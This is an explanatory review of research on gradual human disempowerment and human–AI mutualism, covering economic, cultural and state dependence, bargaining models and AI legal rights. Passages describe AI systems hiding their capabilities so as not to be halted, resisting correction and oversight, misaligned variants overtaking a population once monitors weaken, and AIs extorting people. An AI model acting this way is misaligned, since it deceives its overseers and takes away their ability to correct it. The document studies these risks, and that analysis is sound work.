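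In the United States, about 60% of economic output goes to paying workers, and consumer spending equals about 70% of output. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and workers moved to other tasks. If AI can do almost all mental work better and more cheaply, most people could lose their wages and, with them, much of their influence over what the economy produces. Rising wages would not rule this out, because in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete. People might still live well on investments or state payments while making fewer of the decisions. In the worst case, they could not afford necessities because AI systems had outbid them for land and energy.

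Culture has also depended on people to spread ideas. Ideas that badly harmed a community often disappeared when that community failed, which limited the damage. AI systems that write, select and consume content could remove this limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People posted their conversations with it, the text entered later training data, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. The harm was small, and people still did much of the spreading.

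States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools, and one that relies on human police must consider that they might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. If AI systems also ran the administration and the police, elections could continue, but the government would risk less by ignoring voters.

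Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy state to correct the economy, or a healthy culture to correct the state, can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. This protects people from poverty, but the government no longer depends on their taxes, and they now depend on its payments. Meanwhile, companies that profit from AI can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

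### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people would still own capital. If human labour earned nothing, income would go to the people who own companies, land and computers. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition between cheap copies could push those wages down to the cost of running each copy, and governments could tax anything above that. People with money would also remain the main customers for culture.

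The essay accepts that ownership could become extremely concentrated. It therefore predicts that a few people would hold most of the power, whereas Kulveit and colleagues warn that humanity as a whole could lose power. Kulveit and colleagues' example of rentier states fits the essay's prediction better, because oil revenue makes rulers less dependent on citizens but the rulers stay in charge.

The essay also questions why the few dozen people running the leading states and AI companies would let competition take away their control, since honest AI advisers would help them foresee this. It compares their position to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation can be stable. The essay's guess is that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. But the repeated game also has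 bad equilibria, so these leaders might still fail to cooperate.

The essay also describes how everyone could lose power if AI systems were slightly misaligned but did not seek power. People who insisted on honest AI would fall behind people who did not. Those who did not insist on it would come to believe that AI systems deserve to pursue their own projects, or that the distant future doesn't matter. This is Emerson's cost reduction on the scale of a society, in which people change their values to fit an arrangement they find hard to leave.

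The essay suggests that because the process is gradual, people could wait and deal with problems as they appear, when they would have better information and help from AI. This works only if they keep the means to respond. For example, a strike puts little pressure on an employer that can replace the strikers with agents. Waiting is therefore safer if people could still fix the problem after institutions stopped needing them.

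Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that strengthens the trend and leave out conflict and organised resistance. People also act on what they expect. Depositors who fear that a bank will fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money, and fear of AI could similarly provoke political conflict before AI has the effects people fear. The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues discuss checks and balances and explain why these might fail. But they do not show that resistance would be too weak to change the outcome, and Jedlička's historical comparisons, offered mainly as illustrations, do not show that it would be strong enough.

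Handing over decisions may also be a good choice. The essay argues that well-aligned AI could be more competent and less selfish than human decision-makers, and so give people more of what they want. Dependence would still grow, and the more people depended on the AI, the worse it would be to find out later that it was not well aligned.

### When is a chatbot a parasite?

*Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?* (Hu-Bolz and Stovold, 2025) describes how dependence might develop between one person and one chatbot. The person can find an answer in the world, which takes effort, or ask the chatbot, which is easier but less reliable. With each question, the chatbot gets more information about the person and its guesses sound more plausible. The person gets worse at finding answers alone, and so asks the chatbot more often.

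The researchers model this as a game with three players: the user, the chatbot and the user's environment. Each is in state 0 or 1, where 1 means good knowledge of the task for the user, a more capable model for the chatbot and greater complexity for the environment. The user's chance of having good knowledge in the next round depends on the user's current knowledge, the chatbot's reply and the environment, each with its own weight. If the chance would otherwise be 50%, a reply with a weight of 6 raises it to 99.8%, while a weight of 0.1 raises it only to 52.5%.

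Only the user has a payoff, and the user learns through Q-learning which prompts work best. The chatbot and the environment have no goals and change according to fixed probabilities.

Three measures describe the results. Entropy is how unpredictable something is. Mutual information is how much knowing one party's state reveals about the other's. Suppose the user and the chatbot each split their time equally between two states. If their states are unrelated, the pair is as unpredictable as two coin tosses, with an entropy of 2 bits and no mutual information. If their states always match, the pair's entropy and mutual information are both 1 bit. Transfer entropy has a direction, and is high from user to chatbot if knowing the user's past as well as the chatbot's improves predictions of the chatbot's next state.

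In the parasite test, Hu-Bolz and Stovold set the weight of the chatbot's influence on the user to only 0.1 and made the chatbot's next state depend heavily on its current one. The chatbot's entropy fell while the user's stayed high. Mutual information rose briefly and then dropped, which they interpret as the chatbot learning to predict the user and then no longer tracking them. Transfer entropy was high from user to chatbot and low in the other direction, a one-way flow they call parasitic.

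The test has two weaknesses. The researchers had already set the chatbot's influence on the user close to zero, so the lack of flow in that direction is mostly an assumption. One-way flow can also be harmless, as when a thermometer gets information from a room. A parasite leaves its host worse off, so to show parasitism, the test would also have to compare the user's payoff with and without the chatbot.

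The test also doesn't capture the dependence that Hu-Bolz and Stovold describe at the outset. A user whom the chatbot barely influences would lose little by no longer using it. The weights stay fixed during each simulation, so the user's ability to learn from the environment cannot fade. Their simulations with a highly influential chatbot are closer to the dependence they describe. When that chatbot changed slowly, its state and the user's remained closely linked, and they describe the two as acting like a single unit. They have not yet calibrated the model with data from real users.

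### A condition for stable coexistence

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, models a whole society of people and AI systems. Each has a level of physical viability, psychological trust and social legitimacy, and each AI system also has a level of "developmental freedom". A single score, J, rates the state of the society:

J = αS + βU + γR + δD − λC

S stands for safety, U for mutual benefit, R for reversibility, D for the AI systems' freedom to develop and C for conflict. The Greek letters are weights. Chakraborty assumes that society always moves in the direction that raises J fastest. If x is the list of all the levels, this gives

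change in x = b − Ax − νx³, where A = Q + γG + λK − δM

Here b is outside support, and the term νx³ stops any level from growing without limit. Q pulls the levels back towards zero and evens out differences between connected parties. G represents governance, K conflict and M mutual benefit. (The weight on mutual benefit is β in the score but δ in this equation.)

Chakraborty proves that the society always settles into the same state, wherever it starts, if

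smallest eigenvalue of (Q + γG + λK) > δ × largest eigenvalue of M

The left side of the condition is the weakest restraint in any direction, and the right side is the strongest push from mutual benefit. More governance or a larger conflict term makes the condition easier to meet, because both pull the levels towards zero.

A small version shows what the condition does and does not guarantee. Let h be the condition of one person and a that of one AI system:

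change in h = 0.1 − q·h + m·a − h³

change in a = 0.1 − q·a + m·h − a³

The restraint on each is q, and the benefit each gets from the other is m. Chakraborty's condition becomes q > m. With q = 2 and m = 1, both always settle at about 0.10. With q = 1 and m = 2, they settle at either 1.05 or −0.95, depending on where they start. Strong restraint removes both the bad outcome and the best one, so a stable society in this model may be one in which nobody benefits much.

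The equations also leave out unequal dependence, which is central to Emerson's theory. Chakraborty scores how well each side's supply meets the other's demand, then averages the two scores. If a firm gets everything it needs from an AI system and supplies nothing in return, the pair scores (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, the same as if each side met half of the other's needs. Emerson also averaged the two sides' dependence to measure how closely the relationship binds them, but he used the difference in their dependence as a separate measure of power. A bargaining model can represent this difference by giving each side its own disagreement point.

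Chakraborty's simulations do allow one side to dominate. They use four variables: human viability, AI development, governance and conflict. The first column of results is an index of how well people and AI coexist, and the second is an index of how far AI dominates.

| Setting | Coexistence | AI domination | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate governance | 0.991 | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| No governance | 0.320 | 0.452 | 0.374 |
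| Excessive governance | 0.352 | 0.000 | 0.207 |

Chakraborty also tried 1,225 starting combinations of AI development and governance. About 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to AI domination and 7% to a state in which neither side gained much. These shares are not probabilities, because nobody knows which combination a real society would start from. The simulations also do not test the theorem, because the stability condition guarantees a single outcome and the simulated system has several. Chakraborty describes the simulations as checks on a stylised model rather than measurements of real societies.

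### Measuring dependence

METR (2026) found signs of dependence while studying how much AI tools speed up software developers. The study required developers to do some of their work without AI, and by February 2026 many more were declining to take part because they did not want to work without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. It concluded that the new data were an unreliable measure of how much AI was helping.

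Developers' refusals to work without AI probably made it look less useful than it was. Suppose AI saves half of all developers 10% of their time and the other half 50%. If everyone in the second group refuses to work without it, the study finds a saving of 10%, although the true average is 30%. The more people depend on a tool, the harder it is to find volunteers for a fair comparison.

Developers may refuse to work without AI because they find it slow or tedious, even if they can still do it well, so refusing does not prove that they have lost skill. Some might have agreed for $150 an hour, which would suggest that they could work without AI but wanted more money to do it.

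Even a study with no refusals could confuse the benefit of AI with dependence on it. Suppose a task took a developer 10 hours before AI and takes 8 with it, but the developer is now out of practice and would need 12 hours without it. A trial today would measure a saving of 4 hours, but the developer is only 2 hours faster than before AI, and the other 2 hours come from lost skill. To separate benefit from dependence, researchers would need to know how well the same people worked before they began using AI.

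Other evidence suggests that dependence is not inevitable. People in Normann and colleagues' pricing experiment used a profitable algorithm less over time, and the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted were still far from the society that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

To track whether society is moving in that direction, Kulveit and colleagues propose collecting data on AI's share of economic output, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. A single organisation can measure its own dependence without waiting for these data. The city office, for example, could pause its agents for one day a month and count how many claims its staff decide, which would also help keep the staff in practice.

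## Can mutual dependence keep both people and AI systems better off?

The city office in the invented example could no longer do its work without AI agents. The agents also depend on people, for example to build power stations, make chips and repair servers. If AI systems keep needing people, the relationship might stay a mutualism, in which each side is better off than it would be without the other.

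Mohseni (2026) collects several versions of this hope in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*. The economics writer Noah Smith argues that people may keep well-paid jobs even if AI is better at everything. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that people who remain indispensable also keep their bargaining power at work and in politics. The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects AI to remain subordinate because people set its goals. The economist Robin Hanson argues instead that people can live on income from what they own if everyone accepts the same laws.

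None of these arguments depends on AI caring about people. Mohseni argues that without such care, the relationship will stop being good for people once they lose their leverage.

### Comparative advantage

Smith (2024) explains in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* why someone might hire a person for a job that AI does better. Suppose an hour with a human doctor is worth $200. An AI doctor could provide $1,000 of value, but the same computing power could provide $2,000 if the AI worked as an electrical engineer. Using the AI for engineering and having the person see the patient produces the most value, a total of $2,200. The person has a comparative advantage in medicine because the work they give up to do it is worth less than the work the AI would give up.

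The argument requires a limit on AI that does not also limit people. Computing power is such a limit, but energy and land are not, because people need them too. Smith accepts that if more energy were enough to produce more computing power, AI's owners might bid up energy prices until people could not afford food. Something similar happened to horses, which had a comparative advantage in pulling things. Once motor vehicles arrived, people had better uses for the urban land and human effort that horses required.

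Smith thinks mass starvation is unlikely because building chip factories is expensive for reasons other than energy and because governments would probably intervene. When he reposted the essay two years later, he presented it as a case for laws that stop data centres from taking too much energy and land.

Comparative advantage also does not ensure that people would live well. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that it does not guarantee a job for everyone who wants one, or wages above subsistence. *Why I'm worried about job loss* adds that it does not determine who gets the gains.

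### Dividing resources between people and AI

In Mohseni's model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources. If people get a share x, their payoff is

people's payoff = 1 − e^(−s·x)

Here s is how productive the resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, so their payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. AI raises s, so people need only a baseline share of 1/s to be as well off as before, which is 0.25 if s is 4.

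The AI has its own goal. Its output towards that goal is κ × (1 − x) if people get enough to sustain their labour, institutions and infrastructure, and θ × κ × (1 − x) if they do not. Capability, κ, is how much the AI produces per unit of resources. Independence, θ, runs from 0 for an AI that can produce nothing without people to 1 for an AI that does not need them. The AI may also care about people:

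AI's payoff = (1 − α) × goal output + α × people's payoff

The weight α is its alignment, from 0 for no care to 1 for perfect alignment.

Mohseni separates two benchmarks. The no-interaction baseline is what each side would have without the other, which is 0.63 for people. The disagreement point is what each side gets if bargaining fails. For people it can be lower than the baseline, because an AI that did not cooperate with them could still fight them or outbid them for land and energy. If failed bargaining would leave people with half of what they had before AI, their disagreement point is 0.32.

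Consider an AI with no care for people. On its own, it would use all the resources and produce θκ. With human help, it would produce κ(1 − x), which is more only if x is below 1 − θ. People gain only if x is above their baseline share, and their help requires at least the share that sustains their work. All of this is possible only if

θ < 1 − max(share that sustains human work, share that restores the human baseline)

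With a baseline share of 0.25, the limit on θ is 0.75 if human work needs no more than that share. If κ is 100 and θ is 0.6, the AI would produce 60 alone and 70 if it gave people 30% of the resources, so both sides could gain. If θ is 0.8, it would produce 80 alone but at most 75 after giving people the quarter they need. Raising κ to 1,000 multiplies all these outputs by ten and leaves the limit unchanged.

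The same test applies to Smith's example if the AI's goal is to maximize the total value produced. Without the human doctor, the total falls from $2,200 to $2,000, so θ is about 0.91 and the AI would give people at most 9% of the resources. They would be better off than before AI only if s were above 11. Comparative advantage keeps θ below 1, but people's contribution must also be worth more than the share they live on.

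People could also gain leverage by being able to harm the AI if bargaining fails. If γ is the AI's resulting loss as a fraction of its maximum output, a fully independent AI would give people a share of up to γ. The ability to destroy 30 units of output would be enough to secure people's baseline share of 25% at κ = 100, but would secure only 3% at κ = 1,000. Even a successful threat would not create a mutualism, because the AI would be better off without people.

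### Why people may not get the gains

Bargaining may not settle on a share that benefits both sides, even if one exists. Mohseni assumes that the agreement maximises

(people's gain over disagreement)^(1 − p) × (AI's gain over disagreement)^p

where p is the AI's bargaining power and reflects advantages such as patience or speed. As p approaches 1, people get either their disagreement payoff or the payment that sustains their work, whichever is worth more to them.

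Suppose s is 4, the AI depends on people completely, and 5% of the resources would sustain their work. That share is worth 0.18 to people, which is less than their disagreement payoff of 0.32, so the AI would give them about 9.5%, which is worth 0.32. They would accept because refusing would be no better, but they would have half of what they had before AI.

Mohseni also models one hypothetical path from dependent to independent AI, with the AI's bargaining power rising as it becomes more independent. Exchange stops keeping people above their baseline 27% of the way along this path, although independence does not reach its limit until 63%. Across 16,384 parameter combinations, a share that benefited both sides existed in 62% of cases, but bargaining without alignment produced one in only 37%. These figures depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

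Competition also affects how the gains are divided. If several AIs compete to work with people, they can bid people's share up to 1 − θ. But if several identical groups of people can supply what the AI needs, they undercut each other until each gets only its disagreement payoff. People therefore need to control a chokepoint, something the AI cannot get elsewhere. A coalition of all the suppliers could create one.

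Control of a chokepoint may protect only the people who have it. In one of Mohseni's examples, the 5% of the population that controls what the AI needs stays above its baseline without any alignment until θ exceeds 0.92. The other 95% needs an alignment of 0.81 to stay above its baseline at θ = 0.5. However, Mohseni also gave the majority less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. If the majority had the small group's values for both, it would need no alignment at θ = 0.5, so the gap comes from those assumptions.

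### How much would the AI have to care?

A fully independent AI that people cannot harm has no selfish reason to give them anything. To restore their baseline, it must give up κ times the baseline share in goal output, and people gain 0.63. The AI prefers this to keeping everything only if α × 0.63 is at least (1 − α) × κ × baseline share. So the required alignment is at least

κ × baseline share / (κ × baseline share + 0.63)

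The table shows this lower bound when human productivity stays fixed and when it grows as fast as the AI's capability.

| Capability κ | s stays at 4 | s grows with κ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 (s = 4) |
| 100 | 0.975 | 0.80 (s = 40) |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.80 (s = 400) |

The numbers depend on the units in which Mohseni measures the two payoffs, so an α of 0.80 does not mean "80% aligned" in the everyday sense. Mohseni's more general claim is that the alignment required approaches perfect alignment as the AI becomes more capable. This claim depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, which is that as the AI's capability grows, an extra unit of resources becomes ever more valuable to it relative to that unit's value to people.

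The last column shows how the premise could fail. If people can live well on a shrinking share of the resources, the AI's care for them does not have to keep growing. Mohseni accepts this but argues that technology can reduce people's need for land, food and energy only up to a point. People would also need the AI to care somewhat, because an independent AI that does not care about them loses output on everything it gives them. In the parameter sweep, 42% of cases required an alignment between 0.9 and 0.9999 under the premise, while no case required 0.9 or more when the value of the AI's goal did not grow with capability.

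People may also want to be able to correct the AI, and an AI that values its goal has a reason to resist. Mohseni models people for whom no amount of consumption makes up for losing all control. Let c be the weight they put on control, ρ the chance that they would use full control to correct the AI, and g the value of the AI's goal to it. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, its alignment must be at least ρg / (ρg + c) for it to accept human oversight. This threshold rises as oversight becomes more effective. With c = 0.3 and g = 1, it is 0.67 when ρ is 0.6 and 0.75 when ρ is 0.9.

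### Promises and hidden capability

Even when a more capable AI could benefit both sides, people may have good reason to stop its development. Mohseni gives an example in which an AI with an alignment of 0.8 leaves people all the resources, which gives them a payoff of 0.95. If the AI became 50 times as capable, people would need only 30% of the resources for the same payoff, and the AI's own output would rise from 0 to 70. But the stronger AI may not leave them that 30%. If people expect this, they halt development and both sides lose the possible gain.

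Across a grid of possible future AIs, people wastefully halted development in 65% of cases when alignment was 0 and in 86% when it was 0.8. Moderate alignment made wasteful halts more common because it improved the first agreement, so people had more to lose. The problem disappeared at an alignment of 0.998. A binding promise would also solve it, but a much more capable AI might find ways around the enforcement. Mohseni therefore recommends making binding promises while people can still halt development.

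People also need to know how capable the AI is. Suppose they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If the AI gets utility V from continuing to operate and tests detect concealment with probability η, it benefits from hiding its capability when the disutility of hiding is below (1 − η)V. With V = 10 and a 50% chance of detection, it benefits if that disutility is below 5.

Aligned and misaligned AIs both have this incentive to hide their capabilities, so concealment does not show that an AI is misaligned. The result assumes that highly capable AIs are rare enough that people let an AI continue when it appears weak, and that an aligned AI values continuing. An AI that cared more about letting people make an informed decision would have a reason to be honest. Mohseni advises against basing the decision to halt an AI on capability alone, to reduce the incentive to hide.

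### Can misaligned AIs take over a population?

Developers and customers copy some AI systems and drop others. Mohseni assumes that variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep, which puts those that share with people at a disadvantage. The outcome depends on whether the expected sanction for not sharing outweighs the gain, as it does with colluding sellers.

Suppose aligned variants leave people 30% of their resources, while misaligned variants leave nothing. When misaligned variants are rare, each loses an average of 60% of its resources to sanctions, for example because monitors detect three in four and take 80% of the resources of each one detected. If the monitors come from the same population, detection weakens as misalignment spreads among them.

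| Misaligned share of the population | Expected sanction | Misaligned variant keeps | Aligned variant keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

The tipping point is a misaligned share of 1 − 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. Misaligned variants die out below this share and take over above it. A rare misaligned variant therefore cannot spread, which makes the aligned population evolutionarily stable. But a faulty update that misaligned 60% of the agents at once would push the population past the tipping point. If the monitors came from outside the population, the expected sanction would stay at 0.60, and the misaligned variants would die out even after such an update.

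The less people need, the easier it is to keep the population aligned. If aligned variants left people only 5% of their resources, the tipping point would rise to about 92%. But detection might become harder as AIs become more capable, which would lower the tipping point.

In another of Mohseni's results, several AIs care about people to different degrees. The most caring ones give first, so they keep less and grow more slowly than the others. If any AI with resources cares too little, people's share eventually falls to the baseline share or below, even if the other AIs are generous.

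Sanctions in this model include losing customers and being retired by the developer. The result does not imply that misaligned AIs will spread in practice, because that depends on how large these losses are.

### Legal rights as a basis for trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that law could make cooperation worthwhile even if AI does not share human goals. Today, a company can switch off or reprogram its AI, and a capable AI with different goals would have reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma.

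| | AI attacks | AI does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **People do not attack** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

A contract not to attack would not help, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts could enforce smaller bargains, such as a vaccine in return for computing power. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades would together be worth more to a side than the 5,000 it would get from a surprise attack.

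This calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein expect that including it would generally just mean more trades are needed, but with a discount factor of δ per trade, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3 / (1 − δ). This exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If δ is 0.99, the trades are worth at most 300. The condition is easy to meet if the sides trade often. With one trade a day, each side would need to value a payoff a year away at more than about 80% of the same payoff today.

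Trade also does not remove the bad equilibrium. If one side expects an attack, attacking first gives it 1,000 instead of nothing. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting AIs rights would signal peaceful intentions and give them something to lose, so that fines could deter them. Salib and Goldstein would not grant AIs rights to privacy, self-improvement or unrestricted copying, which could quickly change the balance of power.

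The argument for mutual dependence draws on evidence from human societies. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. These findings make it plausible that trade reduces conflict, but they come from groups of people with similar abilities and needs.

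Salib and Goldstein accept that trade could lose its value to AI. An AI limited by computing power might pay people to maintain its servers, but one limited by energy might prefer to keep the energy that people need to live. A nearly all-powerful AI would have no reason to trade. Salib and Goldstein expect AI to need people for a long time, whereas Mohseni assumes that this need will fade as AI becomes more capable. If it does, the gains from trade will eventually be too small to protect people.

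The two arguments also use different baselines, since Salib and Goldstein compare peace with war and Mohseni compares it with life before AI. Suppose war would destroy 20% of all resources and the AI would have a 90% chance of winning the rest. On average, war would then leave people with 8% of the original resources and the AI with 72%, so both sides would prefer to war any peaceful deal that gave people between 8% and 28%. If people needed 25% to be as well off as before AI, most of these deals would leave them worse off.

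Other proposals offer reasons to cooperate that might last longer. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) suggests that a stable legal status could encourage advanced AI to cooperate. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes a contract that would give AIs ownership of their weights (the numbers that define a trained model) and of the computing power they need. It argues that AIs would benefit partly because the contract would protect them from each other. That reason could remain after AIs stopped needing people, but they could also protect each other under laws that excluded people.

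Hanson's proposal faces the same difficulty, because property income can support people only if someone enforces their property rights. Mohseni argues that once people have no leverage, enforcement must come either from another AI, in which case it matters whether that AI cares about people, or from a constraint within the AI itself, which is a form of alignment. If AI remains a subordinate tool, as LeCun expects, the same question arises about the people who control it, because AI could serve only them rather than everyone.

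### Would an independent AI leave people alone?

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) also favours legal rights for AIs, because AIs that could pursue their goals openly would have less reason to deceive people. In the discussion below the essay, Barnett argues that people could become safer as they lose influence. Hunter-gatherers rarely stand in the way of anyone's goals today, so there is little reason to attack them. Similarly, AIs might be able to harm people more easily but have less reason to do so.

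A commenter replies that AIs could threaten people instead of trading with them. They could demand resources in return for not attacking, then demand more as people became weaker. Each deal would be better for both sides than a fight, but people would end up with almost nothing. Barnett accepts that such extortion could happen, but doubts it would leave people worse off than if AIs had never existed. He expects AIs to create so much wealth that people could still have a comfortable retirement.

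In Mohseni's model, the outcome for people depends on whether the AI wants what they have. If it does not, the relationship stops being a mutualism when bargaining fails, but people are no worse off than their baseline. If the AI does want their land, energy or materials, it can harm them without hostility by outbidding them. Extra wealth helps people only if they receive enough of it, and nothing in the model ensures this without leverage or alignment.

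### Must human leverage fall?

Some very unequal biological partnerships last a long time. Mitochondria, the structures that supply energy in complex cells, descend from bacteria that began living inside other cells. Most of their genes have since moved to the host's nucleus, which gives the host control over them. Domesticated animals also benefit from people who control their care and breeding.

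Mohseni replies that such partnerships last because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism, lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do their work. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. If people survived the way domesticated animals do, they would live on the AI's terms, the outcome mutualism was supposed to avoid.

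These cases show that partnerships can end when dependence ends, but not that dependence must end. Nearly all complex cells still have mitochondria, for example, even in sophisticated organisms.

Mohseni assumes, without deriving it from the model, that human leverage falls as AI capability grows, meaning that AI needs people less and people can do less harm to it relative to its output. Mohseni also assumes that the AI's bargaining power and people's losses from conflict grow with its capability.

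Mutual dependence would end if AI could do all human work and robots could run the whole supply chain for computing. It could continue if new tasks for people keep appearing, as the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have suggested they might. Mohseni therefore recommends monitoring how much AI systems still rely on people for labour, chips and power, because measures of capability alone do not show this.
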